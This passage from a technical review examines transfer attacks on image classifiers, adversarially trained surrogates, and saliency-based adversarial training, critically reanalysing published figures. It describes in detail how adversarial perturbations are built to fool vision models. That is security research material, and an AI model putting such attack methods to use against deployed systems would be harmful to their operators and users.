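The averages include the surrogate, which nearly all of these attacks fool almost every time. Without it, momentum FGSM averages 33.1%, MIG 43.6% and GRA 65.4%. The order of FIA and NAA is uncertain because the 13 success rates printed for FIA average 41.0%, not 38.6%.

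The most informative comparison is between MIG and SIM. SIM averages the loss gradient over copies of the image at full brightness, half brightness, a quarter and so on, and its inventors did not present it as an explanation method. The two attacks have the same average result, and they differ by at most 1.2 points on any of the 13 models. Integrated gradients with a black baseline therefore seem to help because they average gradients over darkened copies, not because they explain the prediction. Consistent with this, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) classify TAIG as data augmentation in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*.

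GRA's results support the same reading. GRA averages gradients at random points near the current image and reduces the change to pixels whose gradient keeps switching sign. It uses no attribution, yet it outperformed MIG by 20 points. MuMoDIG came within three points of GRA here. In the experiments of Ren and colleagues, MuMoDIG beat GRA with five of six surrogates, including by 73.9% to 54.6% with the ResNet-18. Which of the two is stronger therefore depends on the surrogate, but both gather gradients from more varied images than MIG does.

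Some of the low scores reflect the common settings. At the same $\epsilon$, Huang and Kong ran TAIG for 100 steps instead of ten and reported average success rates of 63.80% for the straight path and 88.15% for the random one, against five undefended networks. FIA's advantage over momentum FGSM was also smaller in the benchmark. In its original paper, FIA raised success against Inception-v3 from 57.2% to 85.3% using a ResNet-152 as the source, while the benchmark used a ResNet-50 and found a rise from 37.4% to only 40.2%. The benchmark also fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients, which favours attacks that compute many gradients per step.

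Inner-layer attacks can still do well with different weights. BFA builds on FIA but takes its weights from the intermediate images of an ordinary attack, which aims to reduce the influence of features that only the surrogate uses. BFA had the best result among the attacks that Wang and colleagues group by objective function. OPS, which applies random transformations and perturbations and uses no attribution, had the highest score among attacks that vary the image or the gradient, at 91.2%.

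### Robust models as surrogates

Changing the surrogate can matter as much as changing the attack. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared normally trained surrogates with adversarially trained ones. They made MIG perturbations at 16/255 on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, with each architecture trained both ways. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

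| Surrogate's training | Ordinary targets (%) | Adversarially trained targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary | 32.88 | 48.09 |
| Adversarial | 26.58 | 13.16 |

Adversarially trained surrogates worked better than ordinary ones against both ordinary and adversarially trained targets, but the gain was much larger against adversarially trained targets. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 transfer tests had already shown an advantage against an adversarially trained target. The smaller gain against ordinary targets is less expected, since the surrogate resembles them less.

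Ordinary surrogates were also sometimes better than adversarially trained ones against ordinary targets from the same family. An ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.45% accuracy, while an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reduced it to 11.95%. When EfficientNet-B0 attacked the larger EfficientNet-B7, the ordinary surrogate left 14.35% accuracy and the adversarially trained one left 22.90%. An attacker who knows the target's family may therefore do better with an ordinary model from it, while an adversarially trained surrogate is safer when the family is unknown.

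Awad and colleagues explain their result with integrated-gradients maps. On a photograph of an ostrich, the map of an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 highlighted the head, body and legs, while the ordinary network's map highlighted feather texture and patches of background. They suggest that robust networks rely on features of the object that other networks also use, so perturbing those features fools more of them. This is plausible, but a few maps are not enough to establish it. Awad and colleagues did not test whether attacks transfer better from surrogates whose maps focus more on the object.

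They also say that MIG transfers between architectures because integrated gradients have *implementation invariance*, which guarantees only that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions. A surrogate and its target compute different functions, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Plain gradients also have this property, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, so it cannot explain why MIG would transfer better than PGD.

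The adversarially trained targets were only mildly robust, because Awad and colleagues trained them against perturbations of up to 2/255, an eighth of the size used in the transfer test. A direct 20-step PGD attack at 5/255 already reduced the robust DenseNet-201 to 9.71% accuracy. The 13.16% result therefore shows how well perturbations transfer between similarly trained models, but it is weak evidence about models trained to withstand 8/255 or more.

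## Does training on negative-saliency perturbations make a model robust?

Saliency-based adversarial training (SAT), the defence that Mangla and colleagues built on negative saliency, trains a network on perturbations similar to those in a transfer attack. The perturbations come from the saliency maps of a separately trained teacher, so training doesn't require the new network's gradient with respect to the image. The resulting network is only slightly harder to fool than a normally trained one, and training on random noise produces most of the same improvement.

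### The training procedure

SAT needs one stored map $s$ for each training image, computed for the image's true class. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Mangla and colleagues trained a ResNet-10 or a ResNet-34 as the teacher and computed maps from it with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that keeps only the paths through the network that raise the class's score. In other runs they used a box around the object instead of the detailed map. The student, the network that SAT trains, was always a ResNet-34.

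At each training step, SAT draws a batch of images and looks up their maps. It then picks a direction for every input value $k$:

$$\delta^t_k = \begin{cases} z_k & \text{with probability } \alpha^t \\ -s_k & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha^t \end{cases}$$

Here $z_k$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and $t$ measures how long training has run. SAT adds $\epsilon\,\delta^t$ to the image, with $\epsilon = 8/255$, and clips any value that leaves the valid range. It then trains on the perturbed image and its correct label, using only the cross-entropy loss. The batch contains no clean images.

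The formula uses the map itself, while the negative-saliency step uses the map's sign. The two are the same for boxes, whose maps contain only $+1$ and $-1$. The calculations below assume that a detailed map is reduced to its signs, so that every input value changes by the full $\epsilon$.

SAT starts with random noise and gradually moves to the saliency map. This imitates PGD training, where Mangla and colleagues saw perturbations that looked random at first and became specific to the class only later.

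They set $\alpha = 0.6^{1/10}$, or about 0.95, so the random share is $0.6^{t/10}$ and falls by 40% every ten epochs (passes through the training data). Half of the input values are still random after about 14 epochs, a tenth after 45 and a hundredth after 90. Random signs cancel on average, so to first order the expected fall in the teacher's logit is $1-\alpha^t$ times the fall from a full negative-saliency step. Training lasts 200 epochs, and for more than half of them each image gets practically the same perturbation every time.

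This assumes that $t$ counts epochs, as the paper's text implies. But in the pseudocode, $t$ increases with every batch. With batches of 128 images, the random share would then fall below 1% before a quarter of the first epoch was over, and the schedule would serve no purpose.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Mangla and colleagues tested SAT alone and with two forms of adversarial training. PGD-SAT randomly applies either a SAT perturbation or a PGD attack to inputs. TRADES-SAT does the same with TRADES, which trains separately for correct predictions on clean images and stable predictions under attack. The table gives accuracy under five-step PGD. The SAT rows use maps from a ResNet-10 teacher trained against PGD, which was the best single teacher for SAT alone.

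| Training | $\epsilon = 1/255$ (%) | $\epsilon = 4/255$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47.71 | 0.28 |
| Uniform noise | 61.23 | 2.56 |
| SAT | 63.33 | 3.69 |
| PGD | 77.89 | 61.18 |
| PGD and uniform noise | 82.23 | 55.04 |
| PGD-SAT | 80.72 | 62.49 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 47.03 |
| TRADES and uniform noise | 81.69 | 60.05 |
| TRADES-SAT | 80.65 | 63.46 |

At 4/255, PGD training raised accuracy by 60.9 points and SAT raised it by 3.4. SAT is therefore not a substitute for PGD training.

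Training on uniform noise, which needs no teacher or saliency maps, raises robust accuracy by 13.5 points at a perturbation size of 1/255, compared with 15.6 points for SAT. At 4/255, the gains are 2.3 points for noise and 3.4 for SAT. On Tiny ImageNet, where SAT used the dataset's own bounding boxes as saliency maps, it reached 9.79% robust accuracy at 1/255, and noise reached 9.45%.

Mangla and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ on CIFAR-100 and found that values closer to 1 gave more robust networks. They conclude that the map is useful late in training. But a larger $\alpha$ means more noise throughout, and at $\alpha = 1$ SAT would use only noise, so the result fits the opposite conclusion at least as well. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the student is trained with only the fixed maps, and it was less robust.

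### Does SAT improve PGD training?

The PGD-SAT results are better evidence that saliency maps contribute something noise does not. PGD-SAT beat plain PGD training by 2.8 points at 1/255 and 1.3 points at 4/255, whereas adding noise to PGD training helped at 1/255 but hurt at 4/255.

The gain may still come mostly from better general accuracy rather than resistance to attacks. PGD-SAT replaces some of the PGD perturbations with weaker ones, and training on easier images tends to make a network more accurate in general. Results on CIFAR-100 fit this explanation. PGD-SAT beat PGD training by 3.4 points on test images with only random noise of up to 8/255, but by 0.65 points under five-step PGD at 4/255. Replacing the same share of PGD images with clean ones would have been a useful control, but Mangla and colleagues don't report one. Some of the difference may also come from longer training,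 since they trained the PGD baseline for 100 epochs and report 200 for the students.

TRADES-SAT appears to gain the most, 16.4 points over TRADES at 4/255, but noise alone accounts for 13.0 of them. The TRADES baseline is also suspiciously weak. It has 47.03% accuracy at 4/255, while the original TRADES network, which is larger, has 53.08% on the RobustBench leaderboard under a much stronger attack, AutoAttack, at almost 8/255. On CIFAR-100, TRADES-SAT gains only 0.27 points over TRADES at 4/255.

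### Stronger attacks and missing clean accuracy

In an appendix, Mangla and colleagues attack CIFAR-100 networks with 20 steps of PGD instead of five. At 1/255, SAT falls behind noise.

| Training | Five steps, 1/255 (%) | 20 steps, 1/255 (%) | 20 steps, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25.83 | 27.17 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 33.15 | 36.39 | 2.29 |
| SAT | 34.29 | 34.79 | 2.38 |
| PGD | 45.75 | 45.75 | 30.67 |
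| PGD-SAT | 48.33 | 48.10 | 31.10 |

SAT still leads noise by 1.7 points at 2/255, but by less than 0.1 points at 3/255 and 4/255. PGD training with added noise also beats PGD-SAT at 1/255, by 50.76% to 48.10%, but is slightly behind it at the larger sizes. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 40 changes no figure by more than 0.2 points.

More attack steps should lower a network's accuracy or leave it about the same, but at 1/255 the normally trained network's accuracy rose by 1.3 points and the noise-trained network's by 3.2. The two tests may have used different step sizes or separately trained copies of the networks. Comparisons within one test are safer than comparisons between the two, and SAT's advantage over noise at 1/255 depends on which test we use.

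Mangla and colleagues also ran the attack used in TRADES on the CIFAR-100 networks. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the network trained with SAT had 37.86% accuracy and the one trained with noise had 37.8%. The normally trained network still had 33.45%, compared with 1.94% under five-step PGD, so the attack was too weak to separate good defences from bad ones.

The main results omit clean accuracy, so the figures at 1/255 are hard to interpret. A network can do better under a small perturbation simply by being more accurate on unperturbed inputs. Bunzel could measure how much clean accuracy is lost in adversarial training only because RobustBench lists it beside robust accuracy for every network.

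The nearest available substitute for clean accuracy is accuracy under random noise of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-100 it was 62.21% after normal training, 67.42% after noise training, 66.63% after SAT and 50.96% after PGD training. SAT therefore probably lowers clean accuracy much less than PGD training does, but it also adds much less robustness. The claim about clean accuracy is a guess, because the student is trained on hardly any unshifted images and could do worse on them than on noisy ones.

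None of these PGD tests went beyond 4/255, half the size of the training perturbations and of the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

### How much time does it save?

An epoch of PGD-SAT took about 50% to 70% as long as an epoch of PGD training, which is roughly what we would expect from the number of gradients each method computes. Five-step PGD training computes six gradients per image, including the one for the weights. If PGD-SAT attacks half of the images, it computes 3.5 per image on average, or 58% as many.

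Mangla and colleagues assume in these measurements that the maps already exist. That is reasonable for a dataset that already has hand-drawn boxes or outlines. But on CIFAR-10, someone must first train the teacher, and the best teacher needed PGD training, which SAT is meant to avoid. The teacher can be smaller than the student, and its maps can serve many students, so training one may be worthwhile for someone who trains models often.

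The measurements are also per epoch. If PGD-SAT ran for 200 epochs and its baseline for 100, its whole training run took as long as PGD training or up to 40% longer, even without counting the teacher.

### A network can learn the perturbation itself

SAT-trained networks do very well against one attack, the saliency attack. On CIFAR-100, the student trained on detailed maps from the adversarially trained teacher had 62.99% accuracy under this attack at $\epsilon = 4/255$, compared with 13.03% for the normally trained network. Under five-step PGD at the same $\epsilon$, the student's accuracy was 4.22%.

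The contrast is sharper for a student trained on boxes. Its accuracy under the saliency attack was 63.86% at 4/255, 63.87% at 8/255 and 63.66% at 16/255, so quadrupling the perturbation made almost no difference. PGD at 4/255 reduced its accuracy to 4.0%. The student was evidently robust to one kind of perturbation, not to all perturbations of that size.

The box result needs some caution. A box perturbation darkens everything inside the box by $\epsilon$ and brightens everything outside it. If Mangla and colleagues attacked each student with the kind of map used to train it, the box-trained student faced only this crude shift in brightness, which might not fool a normally trained network either. They don't report whether it would. The student trained on detailed maps is better evidence, since its training perturbations varied in sign from pixel to pixel.

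*Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) describes a similar experiment with a different kind of perturbation. Generating perturbed images took so much computation that the model could train on only one fixed set. On test images perturbed to fool the original model, the new model had a robustness score of 89.13. On images perturbed to fool the new model itself, the score dropped to 78.61. That was still well above the 58.03 of a model trained in the ordinary way, so training on a fixed set of perturbations can improve robustness. But testing with the old perturbations overstates the improvement.

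### Why fixed perturbations teach little

Once the noise has faded, SAT contains no attack. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L_\theta(x+\delta(x),\,y)\big]$$

where $\delta(x)$ is a single fixed perturbation for each image. Mangla and colleagues acknowledge that, without the noise, this is the same as ordinary training on a shifted copy of the dataset.

Adversarial training recomputes the perturbation as the weights change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the attack still only approximates the worst case, so training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. A stored perturbation gives a much looser lower bound, which can loosen further as the student diverges from the teacher.

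A first-order expansion shows what the student can get away with:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_k \delta_k\,\partial_k L(x)$$

If $\delta$ is an FGSM step computed on the current network, the sum equals $\epsilon\sum_k|\partial_k L|$, and the network can bring it to zero only by making every entry of its loss gradient zero. If $\delta$ is fixed, positive and negative terms can cancel, so the sum can be zero while the gradient stays large. The sum can also be negative, in which case the perturbation helps the student get the right answer.

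Suppose the teacher's logit is $2a - 3b$, as in the earlier two-pixel example, and the student's margin is $a + b$. The stored step lowers $a$ by $\epsilon$ and raises $b$ by the same amount, which leaves the student's margin unchanged. A step of the same size against the student's own gradient lowers both pixels and cuts the margin by $2\epsilon$, a weakness that training on the stored step would never reveal.

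Random noise has the opposite fault, because its first-order effect averages to zero and leaves only a mild penalty on the curvature of the loss. But fresh noise covers all directions over time, and the network can't memorise it. This may be why noise does nearly as well as a computed saliency map.

More varied maps also helped. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at 4/255 rose from 3.69% to as much as 8.64% when Mangla and colleagues chose at random between stored maps from two different teachers, but PGD training reached 61.18%.

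Stored perturbations can work if training keeps them up to date. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) carries each image's perturbation over from one epoch to the next and continues the attack from there on the current network. It also transforms each perturbation to match random crops and rotations of the image, and periodically resets the perturbations so that those from early, poor versions of the network do not persist. SAT, by contrast, uses its stored maps without updating them.

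### Weak perturbations can be enough

SAT's perturbations are weak as well as fixed, but weakness alone does not explain the result. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM, recomputing the single step on the current network each time. They changed the attack only by starting it from a random point within the limit. The network had 85.32% clean accuracy and 44.01% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 with 50 steps and ten restarts. With a slightly longer step of 10/255, the robust accuracy was 46.06%.

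They reached 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes on one graphics card, compared with 17 minutes for seven-step PGD with the same speed-ups. RobustBench lists their network at 43.21% under AutoAttack, close to the 44.04% of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. FGSM training requires one extra gradient per image, which makes it about twice as much computation as ordinary training. SAT avoids computing that extra gradient but loses nearly all the robustness.

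### Catastrophic overfitting

Without the random start, the same FGSM training gave 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD attack. Wong and colleagues called this failure *catastrophic overfitting*. It also occurred when they doubled the step size to 16/255, even with a random start.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a network trained with FGSM at 8/255 became steadily more robust until about epoch 13. Its accuracy under PGD then dropped suddenly, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped. Training with one step of DeepFool failed in the same way, so the problem is not limited to FGSM.

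Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, had already explained how this can happen. A network can achieve a low loss on single-step perturbations by becoming robust, or because its loss curves so sharply near each image that the gradient there points in a direction useless to an attacker. Both outcomes satisfy the training objective equally well. They measured the second outcome in an ImageNet network trained on single-step attacks. A single-step attack on this network reached only 7% of the loss that an iterated attack reached, compared with 19% on a normally trained network. The adversarially trained network misclassified 26.6% of images under a single-step attack, but 64.8% when the attack first took a small random step away from the sharply curved region.

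*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) likewise describes a sudden increase in the loss's non-linearity, after which FGSM no longer finds strong perturbations. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the failure to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network output a particular class. In their account, the network learns to use the perturbations as triggers that distinguish one class from another, and then classifies the perturbed training images by these triggers.

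A random start does not always prevent the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that, at 12/255, networks trained with FGSM had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack with or without a random start. Clean accuracy was 61.65% with the random start and 80.23% without it, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the collapse. Stronger noise prevented it and gave 30.17% robust accuracy. *SORA* (2026) lists other remedies, including adapting the step size during training and starting each attack from perturbations saved earlier in the run.

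Storing the teacher's maps protects SAT from this particular failure because the student cannot influence them. A network trained on its own negative-saliency step could make that step harmless by shifting all its logits equally, which is even easier than bending its loss.

SAT's student may still learn to use the perturbation as a clue because the map depends on the true class, as in Zhao and colleagues' account. This could explain why detailed maps from a normally trained ResNet-10 left the CIFAR-10 student with only 10.87% accuracy at 1/255, far below the accuracy from normal training. A failure on unshifted images could also explain the low accuracy, and the student's accuracy on those images would help distinguish the two explanations.

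### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed separating the perturbations from the network being trained, as SAT later did. Their method, *ensemble adversarial training*, takes each batch's perturbations either from the current network or from one of several fixed, pre-trained models. The fixed models' gradients can be computed in advance for the whole training set, as SAT's maps can. Half of the images in each batch stay clean.

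Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet and tested at a perturbation size of 16/256, with attacks computed on the network itself and on three other models not used in training. The table shows error rates, so lower is better. The last column gives the highest error rate across 20 transferred attacks.

| Source of training perturbations | Clean images (%) | Single step on the network itself (%) | Worst transferred attack (%) |
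|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Current network | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Current network and two fixed models | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Current network and three fixed models | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

Training on perturbations from fixed models clearly helped against transferred attacks. A larger network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the models. But the method gave no comparable protection against attackers with full access to the model. Iterated attacks and single-step attacks with a random start fooled these networks about as often as they fooled the network trained only on its own single-step perturbations.

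SAT's results have the same pattern. Its student withstands perturbations like the teacher's but fails against PGD on its own gradients. SAT alone is at a disadvantage compared with ensemble adversarial training because it usually takes perturbations from one fixed source and never uses the current network. PGD-SAT is more similar to ensemble adversarial training, since it mixes stored perturbations with attacks on the current network. The transfer results suggest that PGD-SAT might be most useful against black-box attacks, but Mangla and colleagues did not test it with attacks transferred from unrelated models.

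### The best robust accuracy in 2026

The best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy, according to RobustBench. A very large adversarially trained network, published in 2024, achieved this using 300 million synthetic images in addition to the usual 50,000 training images. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still put the state of the art at about 74%. No SAT-trained network is on the RobustBench leaderboard.

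The 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison is for MeanSparse, which adds an operation to that network after training. A stronger attack designed for MeanSparse reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the network's accuracy without MeanSparse. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues invite such attacks in *RobustBench* because new defences may become adapted to AutoAttack.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% accuracy after replacing the final layer of the leading network with one that compares an image's features with typical features for each class. These typical features depend partly on the other images in the batch, and small changes to an image can make them jump, which hampers gradient attacks. Wang therefore designed a separate attack procedure that includes attacks on smoother substitutes for the network. The original network had 74.1% accuracy under that procedure,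 so the new layer improved accuracy by 2.3 points. The 76.4% is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's 73.71%, and it could fall if someone finds a better attack on the new layer.

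## Which saliency maps give useful training perturbations?

In SAT's tests, the most useful maps averaged the teacher's true gradient over several versions of the image. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards part of the gradient to produce a cleaner picture, can leave the student worse off than no defence. A map's appearance is a poor guide to how well it works in training, but Mangla and colleagues rely mainly on appearance when they conclude that better saliency maps give more robust students.

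### Comparing teachers and methods

On CIFAR-10, Mangla and colleagues used three kinds of ResNet-10 and ResNet-34 teachers: normally trained, adversarially trained and *sparse*. Sparse teachers have 95% of their weights set to zero but classify about as well as a full network. The researchers made detailed maps with guided backpropagation, and boxes with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of the Grad-CAM heat map. The table gives the student's accuracy under five-step PGD at 1/255. An undefended network had 47.71%, and one trained on uniform noise had 61.23%.

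| Map and teacher | Normal teacher (%) | Sparse teacher (%) | Adversarially trained teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, ResNet-10 | 10.87 | 52.43 | 63.33 |
| Guided backpropagation, ResNet-34 | 18.01 | 60.18 | 62.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ boxes, ResNet-10 | 59.61 | not tested | 57.34 |
| Grad-CAM++ boxes, ResNet-34 | 56.75 | not tested | 60.00 |

Guided maps from normal teachers did great harm, while boxes from the same teachers did about as well as noise. Only guided maps from adversarially trained teachers beat noise, and by about two points at most. That advantage did not hold at 4/255, where the student of the adversarially trained ResNet-34 had 1.28% accuracy, compared with 2.56% for noise and 2.76% for the student of the sparse ResNet-34.

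On CIFAR-100, Mangla and colleagues compared more explanation methods, all with a ResNet-10 teacher. Besides integrated gradients, they tried SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added, and Guided Grad-CAM++, which multiplies a guided-backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM++ heat map. The figures are again for five-step PGD at 1/255. Accuracy under this attack was 25.83% with no defence, 33.15% with noise and 45.75% with PGD training.

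| Map | Normal teacher (%) | Adversarially trained teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 39.22 | 40.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 36.20 | 37.56 |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.53 | 34.29 |
| Guided Grad-CAM++ | 21.46 | 34.07 |
| Grad-CAM++ boxes | 31.98 | 32.88 |

SmoothGrad maps from a normal teacher outperform noise by 6.1 points. They also outperform guided maps from an adversarially trained teacher, so SAT doesn't need a compute-intensive teacher if it uses a suitable map. Adversarial training of the teacher added 13.8 points with guided backpropagation but only 0.8 with SmoothGrad, so it seems to correct a fault in the guided maps more than it improves maps in general.

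SmoothGrad's advantage fits the results on transfer attacks. A stored map has to work on the student, a different network from the teacher, and Huang and Kong's attack transferred much better when it averaged gradients over noisy copies. But the advantage is small in absolute terms. At 4/255, the two SmoothGrad students had 4.49% and 4.85% accuracy, compared with 3.22% for noise and 31.01% for PGD training.

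Mangla and colleagues report no student trained on the plain gradient of the true class's logit, so both comparisons omit the map that the argument for negative saliency is about. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients come closest, since both average real gradients. There are many more results for guided backpropagation, but they don't test that argument.

### Mixing two teachers

The best SAT result on CIFAR-10 came from choosing at random between maps from two teachers, an adversarially trained ResNet-10 and a sparse ResNet-34. The student reached 71.01% accuracy at 1/255, nearly eight points above the best student trained with a single teacher and seven below PGD training. All the maps in this test came from guided backpropagation.

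| Teachers | $\epsilon = 1/255$ (%) | $\epsilon = 4/255$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial ResNet-10 and sparse ResNet-34 | 71.01 | 8.64 |
| Sparse ResNet-10 and adversarial ResNet-34 | 66.47 | 6.11 |
| Adversarial ResNet-10 and adversarial ResNet-34 | 63.20 | 1.71 |
| Sparse ResNet-10 and sparse ResNet-34 | 60.07 | 4.55 |

Adding a second map did not help when both teachers were adversarially trained. Mangla and colleagues suggest that teachers trained in different ways produce different kinds of perturbation, which together cover more of the attacks a student might face. Training a student to resist two dissimilar perturbations also constrains it more than training it to resist one. A map's usefulness therefore depends on what else the student is trained on. The sparse ResNet-34's maps were worse than noise when used alone at 1/255, but the best pair included them.

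### Boxes and masks

Some datasets come with bounding boxes, or with segmentation masks that mark exactly which pixels belong to the object. Mangla and colleagues treat these as "weak" saliency maps:

$$s_k = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if value } k \text{ lies inside the box or mask} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They copy the same map to the red, green and blue channels, so stepping against the map gives the crude shift described earlier, a darker object on a brighter background.

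This map contains no gradient, so the derivation of the negative-saliency step doesn't apply to it. If $g$ is the true saliency map, the first-order change in the true class's logit is

$$\epsilon\Big(\sum_{\text{outside}} g_k - \sum_{\text{inside}} g_k\Big)$$

The negative-saliency step makes every term of its sum negative. Here the terms can have either sign, so most of them may cancel, and the total can be positive. In Smilkov and colleagues' ball example, this perturbation would make the white ball harder to see but the dark ball stand out more, so it could lower the class score for one photograph and raise it for the other.

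On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, SAT with boxes scored only 0.34 points higher than noise at 1/255 and 0.14 points higher at 2/255. They scored the same at 3/255. Since SAT starts with noise, the boxes seem to have added almost nothing.

The masks for Flower-17, a collection of photographs of 17 kinds of flower, did somewhat better. SAT had 66.17% accuracy at 1/255, against 64.56% for noise and 63.2% for no defence, and its lead over noise grew to 2.7 points at 3/255. But Flower-17 has only 1,360 images, so if a fifth were used for testing, the lead over noise at 1/255 would be about four images. Mangla and colleagues averaged their results over five training runs and describe the variation between runs as minimal, but give no figures for it.

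Masks helped more when combined with PGD training. On Flower-17, PGD-SAT reached 78.67% at 1/255, compared with 73.52% for PGD training with noise. As with the other PGD-SAT results, some of this gain may come from easier training images rather than a better direction. We also can't tell whether the annotations mattered, because there was no control with a box or mask in a random position, which would produce the same kind of brightness shift without information about where the object is.

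*Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations* (2021) uses bounding boxes in the training objective rather than to make perturbations. On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, its method was more accurate than a comparison version on both clean images and images attacked with FGSM. FGSM is a weak attack, so this is only modest evidence of robustness.

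### Why guided backpropagation gives poor directions

At each ReLU unit, ordinary backpropagation passes on the gradient $r$ from the layer above if the unit is active, and passes on zero otherwise. Guided backpropagation also requires $r$ to be positive, so it drops every path on which an active unit lowers the class score.

The dropped paths can determine the sign of the gradient. Suppose an image has two positive pixels, $a$ and $b$, which feed two hidden units, $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(b)$. If the true class's logit is $h_1 - 3h_2 = a - 2b$, its gradient is $(1, -2)$. Guided backpropagation drops the path through $h_2$ and returns $(1, 1)$. Moving each pixel by 0.1 against the guided map lowers both pixels and raises the logit by 0.1, whereas a negative-saliency step of the same size lowers the logit by 0.3.

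A second class with the logit $2h_1 - h_2$ shows another problem. Its true gradient, $(2, 1)$, is at right angles to the first class's gradient, but its guided map, $(2, 2)$, points in the same direction as the first class's guided map. The two classes differ mainly in the evidence against them, which the method removes.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is computed for. A filter is active only if it partly resembles the image patch it is applied to. Guided backpropagation adds up many active filters with positive weights, so their differences average out and the resemblance they share rebuilds the patch. Ordinary backpropagation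 uses both positive and negative weights, so the resemblance cancels too and the map looks like random noise.

After training, the convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, so the guided map recovers only part of the image. But the map still depends little on the class. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images, and on average the plain gradient maps differed far more than the guided ones. They also used FGSM to make VGG-16, a standard image classifier, label a panda as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed markedly, while the guided map stayed almost the same.

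If a guided map resembles the image with its average brightness removed, stepping against it darkens bright details and brightens dark ones. This slightly lowers the contrast of the training images, and the change isn't specific to the class. That would explain why guided maps make poor attacks, but not why they made the student worse than an undefended network.

The previous section suggested that the student might have failed because it used the perturbation as a clue to the class, or because it couldn't recognise unshifted images. Guided maps depend only weakly on the class, which counts against the first explanation, although even a faint pattern could be enough of a clue. Results on CIFAR-100 count against the second. The student of the normal ResNet-10 had 56.63% accuracy under random noise of up to 8/255, not far below the undefended network's 62.21%, but only 20.53% under PGD at 1/255.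 It could still recognise images without the stored shift, so its weakness was specific to perturbations chosen to fool it. Mangla and colleagues don't report the same noise test for CIFAR-10, where the failure was worse.

### Randomising the network

A map can guide an attack on a network only if it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this dependence by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same even though the network could no longer classify anything.

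They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%, which forces a network to memorise its training images. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps again changed substantially, but the guided map still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures very similar to the guided maps.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the criticism to most methods that modify backpropagation. They tested a small CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16 and a ResNet-50, and found that these methods' maps barely depend on the later layers. The last layer turns features into class scores, so a map that doesn't depend on it can't explain why the network chose one class over another. Methods that average the true gradient, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, don't have this problem.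 Those two are also the methods that clearly beat noise in SAT.

Guided Grad-CAM++ has the same fault because it takes its signs from the guided backpropagation map. A Grad-CAM++ heat map has no negative entries, so multiplying the guided map by it can set entries to zero but can't reverse their signs. If SAT uses only the signs, Guided Grad-CAM++ and guided backpropagation give the same perturbation wherever the heat map is positive. This may be why their CIFAR-100 results in the table differ by less than a point with either teacher.

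*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that confounding factors in the choice of task influence the outcome of the sanity checks, and describes custom tasks on which guided and plain backpropagation do equally well. This is a fair objection to dismissing guided maps as explanations, but it doesn't make them suitable as attack directions, because guided backpropagation discards negative paths by definition, whatever the task.

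Adebayo and colleagues found that integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after they randomised the model's weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. An attacker needs the signs to know which way to change each pixel, so the randomised maps would have given no useful direction even though they looked much the same to a viewer.

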